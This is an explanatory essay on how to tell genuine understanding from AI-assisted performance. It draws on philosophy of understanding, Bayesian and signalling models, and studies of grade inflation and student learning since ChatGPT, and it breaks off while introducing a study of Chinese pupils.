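# Telling genuine understanding from AI-assisted performance

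## What separates performing well from understanding?

Understanding is a grasp of a subject that lets a person explain it, draw consequences from it and adapt it to new cases. Nobody can observe it directly, so teachers, employers and journal editors infer it from performances such as essays, exam answers, job applications, programs and research papers. These inferences have always been wrong sometimes, but they have become harder to rely on since AI systems began to write fluent text and working code on request, because people can now hand in work that is better than anything they could produce or explain alone. Philosophers have long asked what such work might lack, and their answers are a fair guide to what a tester should look for.

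Suppose two students, Ines and Tom, each write a report on whether their town should raise the price of street parking from €2 to €3 an hour. Both assume that demand falls by 3% for every 10% rise in price. The 50% increase would then reduce parking by 15%, so the town would sell 85% as many hours at 1.5 times the price, and its income would rise by 27.5%. The reports are equally clear and earn the same high mark. Their teacher then asks each student what would happen if a supermarket opened a free car park two streets away. Tom repeats that income would rise by 27.5%. Ines answers that the 3% figure only makes sense while drivers have nowhere else to go, that the true figure would now be higher, and that the town would lose money on the increase if parking fell by more than a third.

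### Why one performance is not enough

In *The Concept of Mind*, Gilbert Ryle (1949) collected cases in which the same outward act can come from skill or from something else. A parrot squawks "Socrates is mortal" just after someone has stated the premises. One boy answers a multiplication problem correctly by rote while thinking about cricket, and another gives the same answer by working it out. A drunk at a chessboard makes the one move that wrecks his opponent's plan. A recording of just the remark, the answer or the move would not show whether it came from skill.

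Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, explained this by saying that a skill is a disposition, a readiness to act in certain ways when the occasion arises. Glass is brittle even when nobody is hitting it, because "brittle" describes what would happen if somebody did. Unlike brittleness, which shows itself in only one way, intelligence shows itself in indefinitely many. Ryle compares it to the pride of the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice*, which Jane Austen could convey only by putting her in many different situations.

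When a soldier hits the bull's-eye, that shot alone doesn't show whether he was lucky or skilled. We also need to know whether he can do it again when the wind picks up or the target moves, whether his next few shots get closer if he misses, and whether he can tell the man beside him what to allow for. "There is no one signal of a man's knowing how to shoot," Ryle writes, though a modest number of different performances will usually settle it. Spectators use the same kind of evidence to judge a drunk chess player's good move. Most of his other moves break the rules, he would be unlikely to repeat this one in the same position, and he cannot explain it or even describe the threat to his king.

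The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* notes that readers have often taken Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* as an argument for philosophical behaviourism, roughly the view that talk about minds is really talk about behaviour and dispositions to behave. Many philosophers reject that view. A tester doesn't have to take a side, because even someone who thinks understanding is an inner state can judge it only from performances, and any single performance could have been produced without understanding.

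Ryle's examples mostly concern luck and rote. Repeated success is good evidence against luck, since few people hit five bull's-eyes by accident, but weak evidence against outside help. A source that supplied one good parking report can supply ten, so Tom's record over a whole year could look just like Ines's. The variety in Ryle's evidence (the changed wind, the advice to a neighbour, the explanation afterwards) would separate them, but only if the source is not supplying those as well.

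### What a person who understands can do

Alison Hills, another Oxford philosopher, spelled out the relevant abilities in "Understanding Why" (2016). On this account, someone who understands why something is so can:

- follow an explanation of it that somebody else gives;
- explain it in their own words;
- draw the conclusion from the reasons for it;
- draw the matching conclusion from slightly different reasons, in a similar case.

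Hills also requires the reverse, that the person can supply the right reason when given the fact or a similar one. Tom can perhaps follow and paraphrase his own report, but he fails when the reasons change.

Philosophers often illustrate the point with a child whose parent says that faulty wiring burned the house down. The child has a true belief about the cause from a good source, and on many accounts knows why the house burned down. But the child doesn't know how faulty wiring starts a fire, and couldn't say whether a different repair would have prevented the fire. Some philosophers reply that the child only lacks further knowledge, because understanding is just knowing how the parts connect. Both sides would ask the child the same questions, so the dispute may matter little to a tester.

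The demand for an explanation in one's own words is the criterion most open to challenge, because people can understand how to do something without being able to explain it. Ryle's wit makes good jokes and spots bad ones but cannot state a recipe for either, and a chess player may follow the rules long after forgetting how to recite them. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding*, the philosopher Petri Ylikoski distinguishes tacit understanding, which may let someone predict and handle a thing, from the theoretical understanding required in science, which people show by stating the principles. A cook who cannot say why a sauce thickens may still be excellent. Being unable to explain is harder to excuse in someone who writes an essay or a research paper, because that kind of work consists of stated reasons.

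The philosopher of science James Woodward calls the teacher's question about the free car park a what-if-things-had-been-different question. He holds that explanations work by enabling people to answer such questions. In *Explanation*, he uses the example of a flagpole. Given the angle of the sun, one can calculate the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the pole's height from the shadow's length. Only the first calculation explains its result, because a taller pole would cast a longer shadow, but lengthening the shadow by lowering the sun would not make the pole taller. A student could get full marks on both calculations without noticing this difference.

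Explanations can also be deeper or shallower. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, start from a formula for the height of a particular plant:

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

Here Y is the height, X₁ the amount of water, X₂ the amount of fertiliser, a₁ and a₂ the height that each unit of these adds, and U the unknown sources of error. The formula explains a little, even though it is not a law of nature, because it predicts roughly how tall the plant would have grown with more water. But its prediction fails if the gardener pours on a large part of the season's water on the last day. A theory of how plants grow would presumably still give the right answer in cases like that, so it would explain more deeply.

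Hitchcock and Woodward argue that perhaps the most fundamental way to deepen an explanation is to take something the old one left in the background and make it a variable. Galileo's law of falling bodies, h = 4.9t² in metres and seconds, holds near the surface of the Earth. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius, so we can also use them to work out how bodies would fall on Mars. Ines did the same with the lack of other places to park. Both reports treated it as fixed, but only she could say what depended on it.

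Ylikoski extends this theory of explanations to the people who give them, and suggests as a rough measure that a person understands better the more what-if questions they can answer and the more varied those questions are. By this measure, understanding comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the job. A nurse and a pharmacologist both need to know what happens if a patient misses a dose, but only the pharmacologist needs to know what happens if a chemist alters the molecule.

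However, answering a what-if question is also a performance, and people can memorize answers. The question therefore has to be one the person did not expect. This makes unseen variants, which are changed versions of a problem that are new to the person, a natural practical test.

### Two informal tests

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, proposed two rougher tests in blog posts. He gave no data on how well they work, but people can try them on themselves.

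In *Guessing the Teacher's Password*, a teacher asks why a metal plate beside a radiator feels warmer on the side facing away from the heat. A student, repeating a phrase heard in class, answers, "Eh, maybe because of heat conduction?" But heat conduction would make the side near the radiator warmer, so the answer does not fit the facts. The student is guessing the phrase the teacher wants, which Yudkowsky calls a password. A teacher can tell a password from an explanation by asking what it leads the student to expect, such as what a thermometer will read at the next spot on the plate, because a student who knows only the phrase cannot calculate the reading.

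In *Truly Part Of You*, Yudkowsky (2007) tests understanding by asking whether a person could work an idea out again if they forgot it. A shepherd drops a pebble into a bucket whenever a sheep leaves the fold and removes one whenever a sheep returns. An apprentice who accidentally drops in an extra pebble will know to take it out if they understand that the pebbles stand for the sheep still outside, but not if they learned the routine as magic. The test gets harder as the person imagines forgetting more, such as the proofs of Pythagoras's theorem, then the theorem itself, then the whole notion of a proof.

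Regeneration is too strict a standard for facts that have no reasons behind them. As one reader pointed out under the post, nobody can derive the word for "desk" in a foreign language. An examiner also can't delete knowledge from a candidate's head to test whether the candidate can regenerate it, but can change one element of a problem and see whether the candidate reaches the new answer. Yudkowsky's own example works this way, since someone who has only been told that two plus four is six can't work out two plus five.

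### Hollow performance before AI

The American physicist Richard Feynman visited Brazil several times between 1949 and 1966 and gave courses there, according to *Feynman and his lectures on physics teaching in Brazil*. In *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman*, Feynman (1997) describes a class of future teachers who would answer a question at once but fail to answer the same question in different words. He gave them strips of polaroid, which passes only light vibrating in one direction, and asked how they could find that direction from a single strip. Nobody knew, even after he suggested looking at the light reflected from the bay outside the window. He then asked about Brewster's angle, at which reflected light becomes completely polarised, and the students recited the definition, the direction of polarisation and the formula. They had not realised that the water in the bay was a reflecting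 medium of the kind they had just described. When he told them to look at the bay through the polaroid and turn it, they were surprised that it worked.

The more troubling episode took place in an oral entrance exam for the engineering school. The examiners asked one candidate what happens to light that passes at an angle through a sheet of material with a certain thickness and refractive index. He said that it comes out parallel to its original path but displaced, and worked out by how much. Afterwards Feynman asked him what would happen to the image of something on the table if he looked at it through a glass book and tilted the book. The candidate did not recognise the problem he had just solved for the examiners, and said that the image would swing through twice the angle of the tilt, as it would in a mirror.

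Feynman was a gifted storyteller, and a few classes and conversations are too little evidence for his verdict that Brazil was teaching no science at all. But the exchanges he describes are specific enough for a reader to see where each one failed. They also show that face-to-face questioning isn't enough by itself to expose a lack of understanding. The examiners missed the gap in their candidate's understanding because their questions stayed close to the wording he had learned.

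Those students had at least memorized the textbook. Borrowed competence is good performance that a person cannot explain, reproduce or adapt without an outside source. If a chatbot built Tom's parking model, Tom has borrowed competence, just as he would if his sister had built it. To detect it, a tester has to compare aided performance, which is what a person achieves with AI tools, with unaided performance, which is what the same person achieves without them. Testers usually measure unaided performance with a supervised, or proctored, assessment, in which someone watches people take the test and controls their access to tools. A supervised test would probably expose Tom even if it only repeated the original parking problem, but Feynman's candidate could easily have passed that kind of test.

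Supervision therefore does not guarantee validity, which is how well a test score supports the conclusion people draw from it. The same score can support some conclusions better than others. Tom's mark is decent evidence that he can produce a sound report on a standard problem with his tools, but poor evidence that he would notice when an assumption stopped holding. People disagree about how much noticing this matters if the tool is always available.

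### Cheating, help and not understanding

Arguments about AI in schools and workplaces tend to confuse breaking a rule, receiving help and not understanding, but each can occur without the others. A student who hands in her own old essay for a second course breaks a rule at many universities, although nobody helped her and she understands every line. A mathematician who asks a colleague to check a proof receives help within the rules and may understand the proof fully. Feynman's candidate broke no rule and got no help from anyone in the room, but did not understand refraction.

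In real cases, cheating and failing to understand often occur separately. If Tom's teacher allowed chatbots and he openly declared using one, he has not cheated, but he still cannot answer the question about the car park. If Ines secretly broke the rules by using one, but made it explain the effect of price on demand until she could analyse the economic model herself, she cheated but understands the work. A disciplinary panel would be right under the rules to clear Tom and punish Ines, but its verdict would mislead a town council that wanted to know which of them could set its parking prices.

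## Why does cheap AI output make good work weaker evidence of skill?

Someone who reads a good report usually assumes that its author knows the subject, because people who know a subject often write good reports about it and people who don't rarely do. AI tools can make good reports much more common among people who don't know the subject, with a much smaller effect among those who do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives a way to calculate how much this weakens a good report as evidence of knowledge.

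### A class of 200

In a hypothetical class of 200 students, 100 understand the material. Before AI, 80% of the students who understand it hand in good essays. So do 10% of the rest, perhaps because they memorized a model answer or got help from family. The teacher receives 90 good essays, 80 of them from students who understand the material, so the probability that a student who hands in a good essay understands the material is 80/90, or about 89%.

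Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that is easier to reuse:

odds after seeing the work = odds before seeing it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the person understands than if they do not. Here it is 80% divided by 10%, which is 8. Half the class understands, so the odds start at 1 to 1. Multiplying by 8 makes them 8 to 1, which is again a probability of 89%.

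Now every student gets a chatbot. Suppose that 95% of those who understand hand in good essays, and 76% of the rest do too.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Good essays from the 100 who understand | 80 | 95 |
| Good essays from the 100 who don't | 10 | 76 |
| Share of all essays that are good | 45% | 85.5% |
| Likelihood ratio of a good essay | 8 | 1.25 |
| Chance that the author of a good essay understands | 89% | 56% |

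A head of department who saw only the share of good essays might conclude that teaching had improved enormously, even though no more students understand the material than before. Before reading an essay, the teacher would have assumed a 50% chance that the student understood the material, and a good essay now raises that to only 56%. An exam that was far too easy would have the same effect, because success does little to distinguish people when nearly everyone succeeds.

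AI weakens bad essays as evidence less than it weakens good ones. Before AI, 18% of the students who handed in a bad essay understood the material, and with AI the figure is 17%. But the teacher now gets only 29 bad essays, compared with 110 before, so this evidence is available for far fewer students.

Suppose the teacher then questions everyone who handed in a good essay in an oral exam, and 90% of those who understand the material pass, compared with 20% of those who don't. The oral exam has a likelihood ratio of 4.5. Multiplying this by the essay's 1.25 gives odds of about 5.6 to 1, so a student who passes both has about an 85% chance of understanding the material, nearly as high as before AI.

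Most of that recovery comes from the conversation. A student who passed the conversation without writing an essay would already have an 82% chance of understanding. At 15 minutes each, 171 conversations would take the teacher about 43 hours, and nine or ten students who do understand would fail.

Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the tests err independently, meaning that among students who don't understand the material, those with good essays are no more likely than the rest to pass the oral. That could easily be false, because a student who has a chatbot write the essay can also have it list the likely questions and then rehearse the answers. If rehearsal let 60% of these students pass, the oral's ratio would drop to 1.5 and the final probability to 65%. Feynman's engineering candidate in Brazil passed in a similar way without a chatbot, because the examiners' questions resembled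 the textbook.

### What the work costs to produce

Bayes' rule takes the success rates as given, but people also decide how much effort to put in. The economist Michael Spence modelled that decision in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). A signal is something observable, such as a grade or a cover letter, from which others infer an ability they cannot see. Spence uses the word only for things people can change about themselves, such as their education but not their age. People acquire a signal if the reward outweighs the burden in money, time and unpleasantness. If that burden were the same for everyone, everyone would make the same choice, and an employer could learn nothing from it. A signal can therefore separate people only if the burden is greater for the less able.

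Suppose an employer offers a bonus worth 10 to anyone whose application includes a carefully made sample of work. Making the sample takes time and effort that able applicants value at 4 and less able applicants at 12. An able applicant who makes one gains 6. A less able applicant could make one too but would lose 2, so only able applicants do. The employer finds that people with good samples do the job well, which confirms its belief that a good sample indicates ability. It therefore keeps offering the bonus, and applicants keep making the same choices. Spence calls such beliefs self-confirming.

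AI lowers the costs to 1 and 1.5. Able applicants now gain 9 and less able ones 8.5, so everyone sends a sample. The cost is still 50% higher for less able applicants, but that difference no longer affects anyone's decision. Spence notes that a difference in costs is "necessary but not sufficient" for a signal to work. In this example, the reward must also lie between the two costs, and AI lowers both below it.

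An employer might respond by asking for more samples. Eight samples would cost the able 8 and the less able 12, so once again only the able would gain by supplying them. But able applicants would then keep only 2 of their bonus, down from 6. Even seven samples, the fewest that would separate the two groups, would leave them with 3. In Spence's own numerical example, too, raising the educational requirement uses more resources without improving the sorting.

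*Performance Manipulation* (2026), an economic model of AI-assisted work, describes a case in which everyone leaves the mechanical part of a task to AI, so reaching a given standard takes the same effort whatever a person's ability. In that case, no number of work samples would show who is more skilled.

People can keep using a signal after it stops conveying anything. Spence describes a stable situation in which everyone gets the same education, so employers learn nothing from it, but nobody skips it because employers would take its absence as a bad sign. Polished cover letters may also be becoming uninformative but still expected.

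### Why observers take polish for substance

Spence's employer eventually finds out how good each new worker is. Most people who read an essay or listen to a talk never learn whether they judged its author correctly, and many judge by manner. The best-known demonstration is the "Dr Fox" lecture, which Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly reported in 1973. They gave a distinguished-looking actor an impressive false biography and had him lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about. They coached him to combine double talk, invented words and contradictions with warmth and jokes, as Merritt (2008) recounts in *Bias, the Brain, and Student Evaluations of Teaching*. One audience heard him live and two more watched a recording. The 55 listeners, who included psychiatrists, psychologists and educators, rated him very favourably, and one praised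 his "good analysis of subject". None of them realised the lecture was nonsense, according to Armstrong (1980) in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*.

The experiment supports less than people often claim. No comparison group heard a real lecture. The researchers measured only satisfaction, so they could not tell whether the listeners had learned anything or believed they had. Ware and Williams (1974) made this criticism in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*, although Ware had worked on the original study. They then filmed the same actor giving six lectures on the biochemistry of memory, covering 26, 14 or 4 teaching points in either a lively or a flat manner. They randomly assigned 207 students to the lectures and had them rate what they saw and take a 26-question test.

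| Delivery | Teaching points | Mean rating | Mean test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lively | 26 | 58.0 | 12.5 |
| Lively | 14 | 59.1 | 10.9 |
| Lively | 4 | 53.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 26 | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 14 | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| Flat | 4 | 34.4 | 8.4 |

When the actor spoke flatly, the fullest lecture received much higher ratings than the one with 14 points. When he was lively, the ratings for the three lectures did not differ significantly, even though test scores fell from 12.5 to 9.5 as the content decreased. A lively delivery made the ratings nearly useless as a guide to content, much as AI made good essays nearly useless to the teacher of 200.

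But the students had some reason for their judgment, since those who watched the lively lecture with 4 points did as well on the test as those who watched the flat one with 26. Lively delivery either helped them learn or made them try harder on the test, and Ware and Williams could not tell which.

Forty years later, in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014), Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original video to several new groups of students, who all rated the lecture highly. But when asked about their learning, the students did not believe they had learned anything. Their ratings reflected how much they had enjoyed the lecture. This rules out the most dramatic reading of the 1973 result, that a charming speaker persuaded people they had been taught something. It doesn't show that the students recognized that Dr Fox was not an expert, since a listener can learn nothing from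 a lecture and still think the lecturer is an expert.

A person's manner can also affect how people judge things unrelated to it. Merritt describes how Stephen Ceci, a psychologist at Cornell, taught the same course before and after a media consultant trained him to vary the pitch of his voice and use more gestures. His overall rating rose from 3.08 to 3.92 out of five. Students also rated the textbook higher, at 2.98 compared with 2.06, although he had kept the syllabus the same. The higher textbook rating probably reflects his delivery rather than the book itself, though this was only one teacher and one course.

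Clear writing doesn't always impress people. Armstrong rewrote the conclusions of four management articles to make them easier to read without changing the content, and made harder versions of two. He then asked 32 management professors, most of whom had refereed for journals, to rate the competence of the research on a seven-point scale. They rated the easy versions lower than the others, by 1.7 points for one article but only 0.1 for another. The two harder versions did slightly worse than the originals, so the professors may have been penalising plain writing rather than rewarding obscurity. Armstrong calls the support modest, which is fair given that he tested only four passages. Still, the result fits the idea that even experts judge research partly by how academic the writing sounds.

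Relying on cues such as style used to be fairly sensible, because checking an argument takes effort and people who had mastered a field's style had usually spent some time in it.

### Two early warnings about machine text

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Better Babblers* (2017) that much human talk requires only knowing which words go together. He called these patterns low-order correlations. The simplest is which word tends to follow another, and similar patterns hold between sentences and between chapters. After 18 years of grading essays, he thought the median student mostly learned which terms to use, which ones belong together and which combinations sound good. When he set an exam question whose correct answer differed from the one these associations suggested, most students got it wrong. He called talk based on such patterns babbling, and also found it in inspirational talks and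 in public intellectuals' discussions of quantum mechanics or consciousness.

Hanson predicted that machines would get better at babbling and that schools would have to work harder to stop weak students from using them. He also expected people to set themselves apart from the machines. They might make deeper sense, which he would have welcomed, or they might cultivate a distinctive personal style or talk in ironic references that only insiders follow. Only making deeper sense would help someone trying to identify understanding. He expected machines to imitate poor student essays, but they now write good ones.

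Two years later OpenAI released samples from GPT-2, an early ancestor of today's chatbots. The writer Sarah Constantin responded with *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019). The samples looked normal when she skimmed them, but when she concentrated, she noticed that a news story about unicorns gave them a single horn in one sentence and four in the next. Some of her acquaintances found nothing wrong even when she asked them to look for flaws. She observed that readers who can't follow a paragraph tend to blame themselves and trust the author, as Dr Fox's audience may have done. She suggested that readers treat a passage they don't understand as if they had never read it.

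Constantin had seen the same gap when interviewing job applicants. They all seemed bright in conversation, but the vast majority could not solve a simple maths problem, and those who could had seemed no brighter than the rest. Several readers replied that they could judge intelligence well from casual talk. Constantin answered that such people might be asking probing questions without noticing, whereas she tended to avoid topics that might make someone uncomfortable. Neither side had data, but if she was right, the readers' success came from informal testing rather than general impressions.

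### Fooled observers and uninformed ones

Constantin's remedy was to read carefully, which worked on GPT-2 because its mistakes were visible in the text. Careful reading works less well on a sound essay from a current system. The reader will correctly conclude that the essay makes sense, but still won't know whether the student who handed it in could have explained it.

AI can mislead observers about how many students understand the material, and it can make it harder to tell which ones do. In the class of 200, 171 students wrote good essays, but only 95 of them understand the material. A teacher who hasn't noticed the change still believes that 89% of students with good essays understand, so she expects about 152. A colleague who knows the new success rates puts the figure at 56% and is right on average, but he can't tell which 95 students understand. If he has to decide about every student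 and treats a good essay as a sign of understanding, he will judge 119 of the 200 correctly, compared with 170 before AI and 100 by tossing a coin.

The first teacher can correct her mistake just by lowering her estimate. Her colleague needs new evidence, such as an oral exam, which takes time to collect. Warning people that polished work may be machine-made therefore solves only part of the problem.

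Observers who are fooled by AI-assisted work give undeserved credit to people who don't understand it, but once observers adjust, people who do understand lose some of the credit they have earned because good work no longer sets them apart. Something like this seems to have happened on an online marketplace for freelancers. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that employers stopped paying extra for tailored applications once AI could write them. They estimated in a simulation that losing the signal altogether would cut hiring of the most able fifth of workers by 19%.

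### When good work remains good evidence

AI can improve people's work without making good work weaker evidence of skill. The likelihood ratio falls only if AI raises the success rate of people who don't understand by a larger factor than it raises the rate of those who do. AI can also raise the ratio. Suppose that most of the bad essays by students who understand come from those writing in a second language, and that a grammar tool raises the success rate of students who understand from 80% to 95%, but the rate of those who don't only from 10% to 11%. The ratio rises from 8 to 8.6 because bad grammar had been hiding understanding. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a field experiment by Wiles and colleagues that may be a real case of this. Writing assistance that did not generate text raised jobseekers' hires and wages, with no sign that employers were less satisfied with the people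 they hired. A tool that writes the whole application could well have a different effect.

AI also does less damage to evidence that was weak to begin with. If a smooth writing style had a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 before AI and has one of 1.1 now, an observer who started at 50% confidence would have ended at 60% before and would end at 52% now. That loss is small compared with the essay's fall from 89% to 56%. Given how Dr Fox's listeners and Armstrong's professors behaved, some of the evidence readers have lost was probably always weak, and they may be better off not relying on it.

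Teachers and employers can also raise the standard. Suppose the teacher asks for something better than a competent essay, which 50% of the students who understand the material can produce with AI, but only 10% of the rest can. The ratio is then 5, and a student who meets the new standard has an 83% chance of understanding the material. *Performance Manipulation* gives a reason to think this could work. In its model, the quality of work depends on both mechanical and creative effort, and creative effort is still easier for abler people, so employers can tell people apart by the overall result. But the model assumes that this advantage lasts. If AI takes over the creative part too, the teacher will have to keep raising the standard until hardly anyone can meet it, and many students who understand the material will fall short.

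Another option is to find a signal that AI has not made easy to produce. *When the Scaffold Stays On* suggests that banning AI from an evaluation may restore some of its value as a signal. It also cites work by Jabarian and Reshidi in which stronger and weaker applicants chose differently between an AI and a human evaluator, so the choice itself revealed something about their ability. Spence's model suggests that an offer to answer questions about one's work could reveal ability too, since making it should be easy for someone who understands the work and risky for someone who would be found out.

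## How far have grades come apart from what students know?

The class of 200 was hypothetical. No university could fill in the same table for a real class, because universities record students' grades but not whether they understood the material. Researchers instead have to compare students' results on supervised and unsupervised work, and results from before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

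People use this evidence to support two claims, that grades overstate what students know and that students who use AI know less than they would have without it. Either could be true without the other. If Tom would have learned nothing from writing the parking report himself, using the chatbot inflated his mark but didn't reduce what he knows. If AI led students to study less for a course graded only by supervised exams, they would learn less, but their grades would still be accurate.

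### A take-home exam at Brown

Roberto Serrano teaches ECON 1170, an advanced undergraduate course in mathematical economics at Brown University. In spring 2026 he set a take-home midterm for the first time in 34 years. A gunman had killed two people on campus in December, and Serrano wanted to spare his students the stress of a classroom exam. The exam was closed-book, and he made it harder than usual because students could do it at home.

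The average mark was 96, and 40 of the 86 students scored a perfect 100 (Gioino, 2026, *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’*). In earlier years the average had been between 65 and 80. Serrano's graders then put the questions into ChatGPT. For one problem with a short, direct proof, it produced a convoluted argument that also appeared in dozens of the students' exams. Some of the help probably came from friends, since Serrano told The Brown Daily Herald that students who often studied together had handed in identical exams and lost points on the same questions (*After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path*).

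Serrano told the class that the final would be in person, and that the midterm would count only if the two sets of grades looked roughly alike. Afterwards 27 students dropped the course. The other 59 sat the final and averaged 48, and 19 of them failed. The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent* describes a chart of their individual results, in which nearly all had scored between 85 and 100 on the midterm. Most fell sharply on the final, including three who went from 100 to zero.

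Of the 40 students with perfect midterm scores, 22 (55%) dropped the course, compared with 5 of the other 46 (11%). A student who had honestly scored 100 on a hard exam would have had little reason to fear another one. The average of 48 therefore leaves out many of the students whose midterm marks look most doubtful.

The low final marks may have other causes. A final may be harder than a midterm, although this one had the lowest average of any final in the course's history. The class may have been weaker than usual, but then its average of 96 on an unusually hard midterm would be even more surprising. Some students may have stopped studying after the midterm, and some may have struggled to concentrate in an exam room a few months after the shooting. None of these explains why dozens of students gave the same odd proof, but any of them could have lowered the final marks, so the drop of 48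 points is a poor measure of how much the midterm overstated students' knowledge.

The case is much weaker evidence about whether AI reduced what students learned, because Serrano had no comparable class that went without it. Students who copied their midterm answers might have known just as little economics in 2019, but they would have got a lower mark. His colleague Sylvia Kuo told The Brown Daily Herald that exam scores in her course had fallen over the last year, although the exams had covered roughly the same content for more than a decade. That is closer to evidence that students learned less, but it is one teacher's account of one year.

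### Grades at a Texas university

Looking at many courses helps, but simply comparing grades before and after ChatGPT would be misleading, because grades were already rising. At Harvard, the share of A grades rose from 24% in 2005 to 60% in 2025, and chatbots were available for only the last few of those years.

Economists often deal with this problem with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that after ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rises from 40% to 52% in an essay course and from 30% to 35% in a course with supervised exams. Without AI, the essay course's share would probably have risen by about 5 points too, so the estimated effect of AI is 12 minus 5, or 7 points. The two courses can start at different levels, but the method assumes that their shares would have risen by the same amount without AI. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether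 the shares moved together in the years before.

Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, applied this method to 507,076 enrolments in 319 courses at a large, selective public university in Texas. He used each course's August 2022 syllabus, published three months before ChatGPT appeared, to work out what share of its tasks involved writing or coding. He then compared grades in the autumn terms from 2018 to 2025. Before ChatGPT, grades in courses with a lot of writing and coding had moved in much the same way as grades in other courses. Afterwards, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in those courses, mostly because work that would have earned an A- or B+ now earned an A. The share of Ds and Fs hardly changed.

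The 13 points are the estimated difference between a course that consists entirely of writing and coding and a course that has none. In the average course these tasks made up 24% of the total, which implies an effect of about 3 points. For comparison, the average share of A grades across all the courses rose from 44% in 2022 to 48% in 2025. Nearly all of the exposed tasks were writing tasks. Coding made up only about 1% of tasks, too little for a useful separate estimate.

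Grades rose mainly in courses where more of the grade came from unsupervised work. Chirikov split the courses by how much of the final grade came from homework and other take-home work. Where take-home work counted for little, the effect on grades was only 1.7 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Where it counted for more, the effect was 16 points larger. If students had learned more, or if stronger students had moved into writing courses, grades should have risen in courses with supervised exams too.

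This is good evidence that grades have risen without a matching rise in knowledge, though courses that rely on homework may differ from exam-based courses in other ways that matter. Chirikov also ran a placebo test, applying the same method to oral presentations, where AI should have had little effect. He found that the share of tasks that were oral presentations had no significant effect on grades, but the estimate was a rise of 6 points in the share of As, with a margin of error of about 18 points either way. A test that imprecise could easily have missed an effect as large as the one for writing, so it adds little support.

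Chirikov's data can't show whether students learned less. Grades in exam-based courses did not fall, but many teachers grade on a curve. If a professor always gives As to the top 40% of the class, the share of As will stay the same even if everyone knows less.

### Who gained in Israel

*Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity*, by Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd, compares grades at a leading Israeli university before and after ChatGPT's arrival, in courses where AI was more useful and courses where it was less useful. ChatGPT's arrival raised grades. Weaker students gained most, as in the class of 200, and grades moved closer together. An employer comparing two transcripts would therefore see a smaller difference between a strong student and a weak one.

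Chirikov points out that this study compares courses graded almost entirely on take-home work with courses graded almost entirely on in-class exams, and professors may teach the two kinds differently. He also notes that ChatGPT arrived as students were returning to classrooms after the pandemic, which may have affected the two kinds of course differently. His own study avoids some of these problems by using the mix of tasks within each course. The agreement between the two studies is reassuring because they divide courses differently and come from different countries.

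### Supervised and unsupervised maths tests

Unlike grades, which depend partly on how generous teachers are, answers to maths problems are simply right or wrong. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of problem using records from ALEKS, an online platform that has collected millions of answers. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. Graph problems on ALEKS require them to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen, which was much harder to hand over to a chatbot during the study period.

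One analysis started from 3.2 million records of students practising between 2015 and 2025. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3% among high-school students and 9.0% among middle-school students, with no detectable change in Grade 5. This fits the idea that older students have more freedom to use chatbots while they work.

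A second set of records makes it unlikely that students had just become quicker at word problems. More than 400 American colleges and universities use an ALEKS placement test to decide which maths course new students should take. Some students sit it under supervision at a testing centre, and others at home. The time taken to answer word problems, relative to graph problems, fell by 11.6% in the unsupervised tests but did not change in the supervised ones, where the margin of error was only 3% either way. If the students themselves had become faster, they should have been faster at the testing centre too.

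Rismanchian and colleagues then checked whether the answers were right. Most questions in the placement test adapt to the student, which makes scores hard to compare over time, so they used only the extra questions that ALEKS assigns at random, about one per test. These questions test whether students have retained what they learned.

| Word problems relative to graph problems, eleven quarters after ChatGPT | Unsupervised | Supervised |
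|---|---|---|
| Time taken to answer | 11.6% lower | No change |
| Odds of a correct answer | 85% higher | 25% lower |

Suppose 60% of students used to answer a typical word problem correctly. These changes in the odds would raise that to about 74% at home and lower it to about 53% at the testing centre. The supervised results suggest that new students had got worse at word problems, but a college that saw only the unsupervised results would think they had improved.

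The difference between the two columns is strong evidence that unsupervised scores now overstate what students know. The evidence that students know less is weaker, because it depends on the supervised column alone. The supervised figure comes from 6,698 answers to 66 questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a 2% fall in the odds to a 44% fall. The result is also close to the usual threshold for significance. Randomly relabelling which questions were word problems produced a result this large in 5.6% of shuffles, or 2.7% when labels were swapped only between questions of similar difficulty.

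The opposite movements could have two separate causes, although Rismanchian and colleagues argue that they rule out explanations other than AI, since a change in the curriculum, say, should have affected both groups of students in the same direction. Suppose students' reading got worse after the pandemic, which made word problems harder but might have had little effect on graph problems. Scores on word problems would fall at the testing centre, while at home a chatbot would hide the weakness. AI would then explain why the unsupervised scores rose but not why the supervised ones fell.

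The researchers also couldn't see whether any student had used AI. The practice records and placement tests come from different groups of students, so the researchers can't show that the students who rushed through practice are the ones who later got answers wrong. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, the publisher that owns ALEKS.

### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) follows 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China over 30 months to examine whether AI use reduces knowledge. The local education bureau had their homework scores, the time they took over each assignment and their results in monthly closed-book exams. In June 2025, the bureau asked the pupils when they had first used generative AI, and about 80% had already started.

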